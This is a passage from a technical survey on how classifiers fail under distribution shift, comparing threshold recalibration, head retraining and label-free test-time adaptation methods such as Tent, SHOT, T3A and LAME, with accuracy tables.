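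The most extreme domain contains documents forged with AI tools. The source head's accuracy there is 47.83% and its AUC 54.11%, so its scores barely separate forged documents from real ones. A target probe reaches 87.51% accuracy. In the Gaussian terms used above, the two heads are nearly perpendicular. The accuracies of all the detectors tested on this domain are multiples of 1/92, which suggests a test set of about 92 images. With a set that small, the probe's standard error would be 3 to 4 points, still far less than the 40-point gap between the probe and the source head. GraRA raises accuracy only to 58.52%, because half of the documents it takes as provisional fakes are real.

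### When a new threshold is enough

Other detectors improve without a new direction. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, froze nine published detectors and changed only the threshold on the score, choosing the value that maximized accuracy on 100 labelled images from the target. On the GenImage benchmark, where the training fakes come from one image generator and the test fakes from eight, the new threshold removed between 16% and 89% of the average error, depending on the detector. The table gives the accuracy on five of the generators for the detectors with the smallest and largest reductions.

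| Generator | RINE, original threshold | RINE, new threshold | CNNSpot, original threshold | CNNSpot, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 53.2% | 97.3% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| ADM | 56.7% | 92.9% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| Midjourney | 69.4% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 76.1% |
| VQDM | 89.0% | 98.7% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| BigGAN | 86.2% | 98.5% | 50.0% | 49.1% |

RINE, which uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, is a clear case of offset. Unfamiliar fakes lack some of the artefacts that the detector learned, so their scores move towards those of real images, but most stay above them. Before the correction, RINE did little better than guessing on GLIDE images, although its scores separated them from real ones almost perfectly. CNNSpot's scores barely separate ADM, VQDM and BigGAN images from real ones at any threshold, which rules out a simple offset. Without a target probe on its features, we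 can't tell whether the boundary points the wrong way or the classes have mixed. Both detectors received the same images, so the type of failure depends on the encoder as well as on the shift.

Yang and colleagues justify the single number by assuming that, wherever new fakes occur, they are more likely than the training fakes by the same factor. Since the probabilities in each distribution must add up to one, this factor can differ from 1 only if the new fakes occupy just part of the region that the training fakes did. That is an odd description of unfamiliar fakes, so the measured gains are better evidence for the single number than the derivation is.

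For broken spurious correlations, Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiplied each class's predicted probability by a constant chosen on validation data with group labels. Multiplying a probability by s adds ln s to the class's score, so this method too changes only the biases. They also tried separate constants for each of 20 feature clusters. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

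| Dataset | ERM head | One constant per class | Separate constants per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| FMoW | 34.5% | 35.7% | 36.2% |

On CelebA, the new biases remove 74% of the worst group's error, about as much as the 78% that Kirichenko and colleagues removed with a whole new head. On Waterbirds they remove 22%, compared with 72% for a new head. The networks differ, so these comparisons are approximate. Part of the worst group's gain comes from lowering accuracy on other groups, but the average accuracy over the four groups still rises from 77.7% to 91.2% on CelebA. On Waterbirds it barely changes, from 89.4% to 89.8%. The CelebA head's main fault is an offset that makes it predict blond hair, the rarer class, too seldom.

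The two-coordinate example shows why Waterbirds is different. The background adds 2.94 to the score of a bird over water and subtracts 2.94 from the score of a bird over land. Landbirds over water therefore score too high and waterbirds over land too low, and moving the threshold to help one group hurts the other. On group-balanced data the error is 5.3%, and no other single threshold lowers it. Using a threshold of 2.94 for water and −2.94 for land cancels the background's effect and lowers the error to 2.28%. A new linear head reaches the same error by rotating the boundary.

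Two opposite offsets can thus look like one rotation. Seo and Han's clusters are an example, since images with the same background tend to fall into the same cluster. The same could be true of the fake-image detector. Each of its 14 domains averages about five types of forgery, and if each type shifts the scores by a different amount, the AUC within the domain falls even though each type has its own suitable threshold. The probe would still have to rotate the boundary, but the cause would be several offsets that can be identified from the features.

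On the satellite images in FMoW, by contrast, neither version of the constants gains more than 1.7 points, and Lee and colleagues gained only 1.4 points by retraining the last layer. It seems that no change to the head would fix most of that error.

Medical images and language models provide further cases:

- **Chest X-rays.** On a benchmark for pneumonia in children, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 78.7% with a threshold chosen on validation data. The best possible threshold gives 87.0%. A threshold that uses only unlabelled test images and an assumed share of sick children gives 86.3%. Offset explains at least 8.3 points of the 21.3-point error.
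- **Compliance in language models.** *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a detector in each of 20 domains and applied it to the others. The average AUC was 95.2% within a domain and 94.3% across domains, so the direction carried over. A threshold set to produce 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% elsewhere, but between 26% and 31% in the worst twentieth of cases.
- **Risk detection in language models.** In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes fell from AUCs of at least 99.6% to between 70.1% and 86.0% on a set of 70 closely matched pairs. Choosing a new threshold with labels from such pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%. Offset can't explain this failure, but the test doesn't distinguish rotation from overlap.
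- **Tissue images.** *PRISM* (2026) moved probes on pathology models between hospitals and between datasets that define the labels differently. The AUC stayed between 85% and 99.6% across hospitals but fell to about 50% when the definition changed.

Changing the definition of a label can rotate the boundary, since the class now depends on different properties of the image. Shi and colleagues' test with digits and photographs is an even purer case, because no threshold on a digit score can help classify the photograph. A new head improved accuracy by 28.0 to 35.6 points for all seven encoders trained without labels, four of which were autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their input).

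### How far the errors lie from the boundary

Few studies measure distances directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives the formula. If the head predicts class m for a feature vector h, the distance to the boundary with class k is

|(w_m − w_k)·h + b_m − b_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports distances to the decision boundary for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Test digits were 5.86 from the boundary on average, and pictures of clothing were 4.77 from it. The closest clothing picture was 1.99 away. The network can only output a digit, so every prediction for clothing is wrong, and these errors were on average about 80% as far from the boundary as the test digits. But clothing is a new class that no head could label correctly, so the result may not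 carry over to shifted versions of known classes.

A point's distance from the boundary before the shift is a better guide to whether it will fail. If a shift changes a score by at most t, it can flip only predictions whose scores were within t of the threshold. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this in a simulation and found that the share of source points with a margin smaller than the shift's effect closely matched the error after the shift. In the offset example, the negative points that fail are those that began within 1.5 of the boundary. After the shift they lie up to 1.5 beyond it, so some are no longer near it.

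Confidence is a common substitute for distance from the boundary, and it still helps separate correct from wrong predictions on corrupted images. For CIFAR-10 under 19 kinds of corruption, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that a random correct prediction was more confident than a random wrong one 81.5% of the time. In the Gaussian example, this measure is 80% after rotation and 80% after overlap, so 81.5% is compatible with either. The network was most overconfident under noise, with average confidence 38 points above accuracy. Confidence was much less informative in a vision-language model, whose answers aren't limited to fixed classes. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 68.4% on clean images and 58.8% under strong noise, where values up to about 54% could arise by chance.

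Classifiers make more confident errors on new subtypes of known classes than on corrupted images. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognize broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. On four datasets, accuracy on unseen subtypes was 30% to 70%, while average confidence was 64% to 90%. They also corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the new ones. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 points on the new subtypes. Corrupted images seem to move towards the boundary, while many new subtypes land well inside the wrong class.

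Accuracy and average confidence together set a lower limit on the average confidence of the errors. On Living-17, a BREEDS dataset with 17 classes, the ResNet-50 was right on 56.8% of unseen-subtype images, and its average confidence across all of them was 84.4%. Even if every correct prediction had a confidence of 100%, the wrong ones would average 64%. For a smaller network on CIFAR-100, the limit is 71%.

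Very confident predictions can nevertheless be reliable. *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2025) sorted predictions by confidence and found that accuracy approached 100% as confidence approached 1, even under severe shift. For the fake-image detector, Xie and colleagues found that the provisional examples, the images with the highest and lowest scores, had the right label 94.7% of the time on average. Among the AI-forged documents, however, only 78.4% of the provisional real examples and 51.4% of the provisional fakes had the right label. Across the 14 domains, this precision closely followed the source head's AUC (rank correlation 0.94). Extreme scores are therefore reliable where the source head still ranks the target inputs well, but where the boundary has turned by nearly 90 degrees, errors are as common far from it as close to it.

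Adaptation can also move errors away from the boundary. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (2026) counted wrong predictions that became more confident after entropy minimization. Under a shift in the text input, these made up 46.5% of all predictions, and the total error rate was 56.0%.

Confident errors may still be recoverable. Su and colleagues' networks made confident errors on Living-17, and HaoChen and colleagues removed 38% of the error on that dataset with a better head. However, they used a different encoder, which they had trained without labels on images from both sets of subtypes.

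## Adapting without labels as a test of preserved class structure

Methods that adapt a model to unlabelled target data provide evidence about class structure without the labels that a target probe needs. They can use only the model's own predictions and the arrangement of the target inputs, so if they correct errors, some class structure must have survived the shift.

The layers where class structure must have survived depend on which part of the network the method changes. A method that adjusts only the head relies on the frozen penultimate features, as a target probe does. A method that adjusts the encoder may restore structure that the original penultimate features had lost, as long as earlier layers kept it.

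### How entropy minimization moves a boundary

Entropy minimization adjusts a model so that its predictions on the target inputs become more confident. With two classes, if p is the probability of the positive class, the entropy and its derivative are

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

dH/dp = ln((1 − p)/p)

*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses this derivative to work out what one training step does. The derivative is negative when p is above ½ and positive when p is below ½, so gradient descent moves p further towards the class the model already predicts. In terms of the score s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the derivative is −s·p(1 − p). It is zero on the boundary and largest in magnitude at a confidence of about 82%. At 99% it is only a fifth as large.

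An input's own gradient never pushes it across the boundary, so predictions change class only because all the inputs share the same parameters. In the offset example, the class means lie at 3.5 and −0.5 on the first coordinate, and the head's boundary is at 0. Suppose the method can only add a constant to that coordinate, which has the same effect as sliding the boundary. The average entropy depends mainly on how many points lie near the boundary, so gradient descent slides the boundary towards sparser regions. It moves right from 0, away from the mean of the negative class, and stops at 1.5, midway between the class means. The error falls from 15.44% to 2.28% without labels.

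With an offset of 2.5 instead of 1.5, the means are at 4.5 and 0.5, and the boundary is initially to the left of both. The data are now sparser further left, so the boundary moves away from them until the model predicts the positive class for everything. The outcome changes at an offset of about 2, where the head misclassifies half of the negative class.

In the overlap case, no sparse region separates the classes, so the boundary drifts to one side. The boundary also drifts after rotation, although the classes are still separate. Successful adaptation is therefore evidence that the classes are still separate, but they may be separate even when it fails.

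### Tent adjusts the encoder

Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, leaves the head alone. It works on the encoder's normalization layers, which rescale each channel (one feature measured across the image) to a standard range. For each batch of target images, it takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel over the batch, and discard the values from training.
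2. Replace each value x by γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are parameters that the model learned in training.
3. Calculate the predictions and their average entropy.
4. Update γ and β by one gradient step, which takes effect from the next batch.

These parameters make up less than 1% of the model. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a 26-layer residual network misclassified 40.8% of images without adaptation, 17.3% with new values of μ and σ alone, and 14.3% with Tent. Computing the new statistics involves no predictions, yet it accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points by which Tent reduced the error.

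On the same benchmark, Uselis and Oh's target probe misclassified 29.7% of images using a ResNet-18's frozen penultimate features. Tent used no labels and had about half that error rate. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the images still contain the class information and that much of the error remaining after a target probe comes from an encoder whose normalization no longer suits its input.

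Wang and colleagues also compared features of noisy images before and after adaptation. New statistics moved the noisy features towards those of clean images, while Tent moved them closer to the features of a network that had adapted using the target labels. When Tent updated only the last layer, accuracy rose at first and then fell. When it updated the whole network, accuracy never exceeded that of the unadapted model.

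Tent can also fail when class structure is available. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Another method, trained on both labelled source images and unlabelled target images, had an error of 38.7%. Tent probably failed because too few of the initial predictions were correct, as in the example with the larger offset.

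### Adapting on misclassified images only

Wang and colleagues based Tent on the observation that confident predictions are more often correct, which suggests that correct predictions guide the others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes one later method, EATA, that takes this further by updating the model only on images whose prediction entropy is below a threshold.

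Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this explanation by adapting a model only on images it had misclassified. They divided ImageNet photos with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into an adaptation set and a holdout set. For each of seven values of k from 1 to 50, they made a copy of the adaptation set and removed every image whose true class was among the model's top k guesses. They then ran Tent on each copy and measured accuracy on the same holdout set.

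| Images removed from the adaptation set | Accuracy gain on the holdout set |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| True class was the top guess | 10.50 points |
| True class was among the top ten guesses | 7.88 points |

Removing every correctly classified image, 45% of the set, left 85% of the accuracy gain. The removed images also had the most confident predictions, with an average entropy of 1.85 nats against 2.84 for the whole set. Every initial prediction in the reduced set was wrong, so the first steps could only make the model more confident in wrong answers, yet accuracy on other images rose. Near misses between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, can't fully explain the gain, because much of it remained when the true class was outside the model's top ten predictions.

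The result shows that Tent does not need correct predictions to adapt. Misclassified images evidently contain information that helps the model with other images. One possibility is that they lie in roughly the right groups, so pulling each group together improves the features even if the group's label is wrong. Another is that the noise distorts all images in a similar way, so any batch of noisy images is enough to correct for it. The new values of μ and σ make this kind of correction, and an improvement from them would be weak evidence of whether the misclassified images are grouped by class.

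The experiment also doesn't show that the misclassified images were separable in the original penultimate features, because Tent changes the encoder. It doesn't show how many of those images the model classified correctly after adaptation either, because the holdout set included images that the model had classified correctly from the start.

### When tight clusters stop matching the classes

To see how the features change, Press and colleagues ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on a ResNet-50 with three collections of corrupted ImageNet images. They limited the analysis to 16 broad classes and grouped the features into 16 clusters with k-means. They then measured the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster and is high when clusters are tight and well separated. They also measured the shift distance, which is the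 average distance between the cluster centres and the class averages of clean images, after pairing each centre with one class so that the distances are as small as possible.

Accuracy first rose and then fell. While it rose, the clusters tightened and stayed close to the class averages of clean images. Larger gains in the silhouette score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70). After many more steps, the clusters drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell most where they drifted furthest (correlation −0.79). The silhouette score still rose in more than 98% of cases across both phases.

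Tight clusters are weak evidence of class structure because k-means finds them without labels, so the silhouette score can be high even if each cluster mixes several classes. Tent leaves the classifier head fixed, so a cluster that drifts can end up on the wrong side of a decision boundary even if it stays tight.

Lin and colleagues explain these results by comparing entropy minimization to k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. In entropy minimization, the model's prediction acts as the assignment and the gradient step as the update. Both procedures depend heavily on where they start. Press and colleagues illustrated this with points drawn from several Gaussian clouds. The points gathered into the correct clusters when the initial centres were well placed, but when the centres were shifted, the clusters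 looked good at first and ended up mixing the classes.

The comparison also explains why these methods need batches. Lin and colleagues measured 56.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without adaptation and 78.7% for Tent with batches of 20 images. With one image at a time, Tent's accuracy fell to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. One image gives no group to average over, so each step mainly reinforces the existing prediction, and μ and σ also become unreliable.

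Press and colleagues used the link between clustering and accuracy to estimate accuracy without labels. They adapt the model for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 images change class, giving more weight to images with confident initial predictions. They reason that adaptation should change few predictions if the features are already well clustered. On 23 datasets, the estimate differed from the true accuracy by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best alternative. On CIFAR-10, however, at most about five images changed class per dataset, and the average error was 16.64 points. The method estimates the source model's accuracy, so it can't separate recoverable error from the rest.

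### Changing the head, the encoder or only the predictions

T3A changes only the head, so it tests the frozen features more directly than Tent does. The method, introduced in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021), starts a collection for each class with that class's weight vector from the source head. When a target input arrives, T3A rescales its feature vector to length 1 and adds it to the collection for the predicted class. It keeps only the entries with the lowest entropy and uses their average as the new weight vector for that class, without gradient descent.

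SHOT does the reverse. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, freeze the head and retrain the encoder so that the target features fit it. Part of the loss is

(average entropy of the predictions) − (entropy of the average prediction)

The second term rewards the model for using all classes equally often. With two classes, the term is 0 if the model confidently puts every input into one class and −0.69 if it confidently puts half into each, so minimising the loss favours the even split. SHOT also computes an average feature vector for each class from the target data, labels every input with the class whose average is nearest, and trains the encoder on these labels.

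On three digit-recognition tasks, SHOT raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 98.3%, nearly matching the 98.8% of a network trained with target labels. Adaptation without labels can therefore recover almost all the lost accuracy when the classes form clear groups and the encoder can be updated.

Iwasawa and Matsuo compared several methods on DomainBed datasets, using a ResNet-50 and one unseen domain at a time. One of these datasets, TerraIncognita, contains photos of wild animals from cameras in different places. The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain.

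| Method | Part changed | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 74.3% | 84.1% | 66.9% | 45.8% | 67.8% |
| T3A | Head | 76.0% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 44.6% | 68.5% |
| Entropy minimization on the head | Head | 72.4% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 42.4% | 66.4% |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 75.4% | 87.0% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 68.0% |
| SHOT | Encoder | 61.6% | 84.8% | 68.0% | 34.6% | 62.3% |

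T3A has the best average, but its gain is only 0.7 points, and in the table it improves accuracy on three of the four datasets. In a separate comparison, *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) found that T3A was the only one of four such methods to improve accuracy on every dataset.

SHOT probably did poorly on VLCS and TerraIncognita because it pushes its predictions toward equal class sizes, and both datasets have very uneven ones. The test also required each method to adapt while making predictions, whereas Liang and colleagues designed SHOT to make several training passes over the whole target set.

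LAME changes neither the encoder nor the head. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, had found that adaptation methods could fail catastrophically outside the scenario for which their settings were chosen, and proposed LAME as a conservative alternative. As *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) explains, it keeps each prediction close to the source model's while encouraging similar inputs to have similar labels. It repeatedly updates each input's probabilities by the rule

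new probability of class k ∝ (source probability of class k) × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼₖ)

where zⱼₖ is the current probability of class k for neighbour j, and wⱼ is a weight for how similar that neighbour is. Suppose the source model gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and 40% of being a dog. If the neighbours' weights add up to 1 and they favour dog by 80% to 20%, the dog probability rises to 55% and the prediction changes. LAME therefore improves accuracy only if neighbours in the frozen features tend to share a class in cases where the head is wrong.

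A 2026 comparison, *Technical note on*, suggests they often don't. It tested methods without gradient steps on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over seven corruptions at severities 2 and 3. Its table includes AdaNPC, the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier.

| Encoder | No adaptation | T3A | LAME | AdaNPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 60.2% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
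| CLIP | 78.7% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 74.5% |

LAME lowered accuracy for all three encoders, and T3A changed it by less than 1.5 points either way. AdaNPC gained 5.0 points on ResNet-50 but lost 4.2 on CLIP. These results come from three random seeds and one benchmark. The same study also ran Tent, which gained 4.8 points on ResNet-50 and almost nothing on the other two encoders. The Tent run used a different ResNet-50 checkpoint with a baseline of 68.5%, so its gain can't be compared directly with those in the table.

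### Why head-only methods fall short of a target probe

Iwasawa and Matsuo also refit only the head using target labels, which raised accuracy on VLCS from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% from retraining the whole network. T3A gained 2.3 to 2.8 points on VLCS in their main tests, about a quarter as much, although the baselines differ slightly. On the fake-image detector, GraRA recovered just under a third as much as a target probe. The gains from adapting only the head without labels thus understate how much class structure the frozen features contain.

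Based on the two-dimensional example, we would expect much better results. After the 60-degree rotation, averaging the features of each predicted class gives (1.17, 1.18) and (−1.17, −1.18). Using these averages as the new weight vectors turns the boundary by about 45 degrees and lowers the error from 15.87% to 2.65%. Repeating the step brings the error close to the optimal 2.28%. In the overlap case, the same procedure leaves the boundary where it was. Unlike sliding the boundary, averaging uses the full feature vectors, so it can distinguish rotation from overlap without labels.

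The procedure depends on the source head being right more often than wrong, because the clusters have no labels. After an 80-degree rotation, the head's error is 36.4%, and one round of averaging lowers it to 8.9%. After a 100-degree rotation, the error is 63.6%, and one round raises it to 91.1%. As with the 180-degree turn, unlabelled data can't reveal the mistake.

With many classes, a head can be right on most inputs but wrong on nearly all of one class. If the source head labels most sketched dogs as cats, the feature average for "cat" moves towards the dogs, and the next round labels even more of them as cats. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy minimization pushes the first probability towards 1, although the correct class was a close second.

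Adaptation works better with better initial labels. On Office-Home, the model scored 60.2% without adaptation. SHOT raised this to 64.1% by training on the model's own confident predictions, and to 68.9% by training on labels from the class averages. So the target features contained grouping information that the source head's predictions did not capture.

Label-free methods get some of their information from assumptions about the classes rather than from the features. On Office-Home, entropy minimization alone lowered the accuracy of SHOT's network from 60.2% to 55.5%, and adding the term that favours equal class sizes raised it to 70.5%. In the example with an offset of 2.5, this term would also stop the collapse, because it moves the boundary to the point that leaves half of the data on each side. That point separates the classes only because they are equally common. With uneven classes,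 the term would make the boundary cut through the larger one. A gain from SHOT is therefore evidence of class structure only to the extent that its assumption about class sizes holds.

Breaking a class into fragments causes a further loss. Athreya and Rosen found that under severe noise most images fell outside the main cluster of their class, and a method without labels has to assign them to some cluster, which may be the wrong one. On VisDA-2017, SHOT raised accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 58.2% but lowered it on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%, perhaps because some real cars joined the truck cluster. The same run raised accuracy on knives from 6.3% to 94.9%, so even a class that the source head almost never recognizes can form a coherent group, and the few correct predictions can be enough to identify it.
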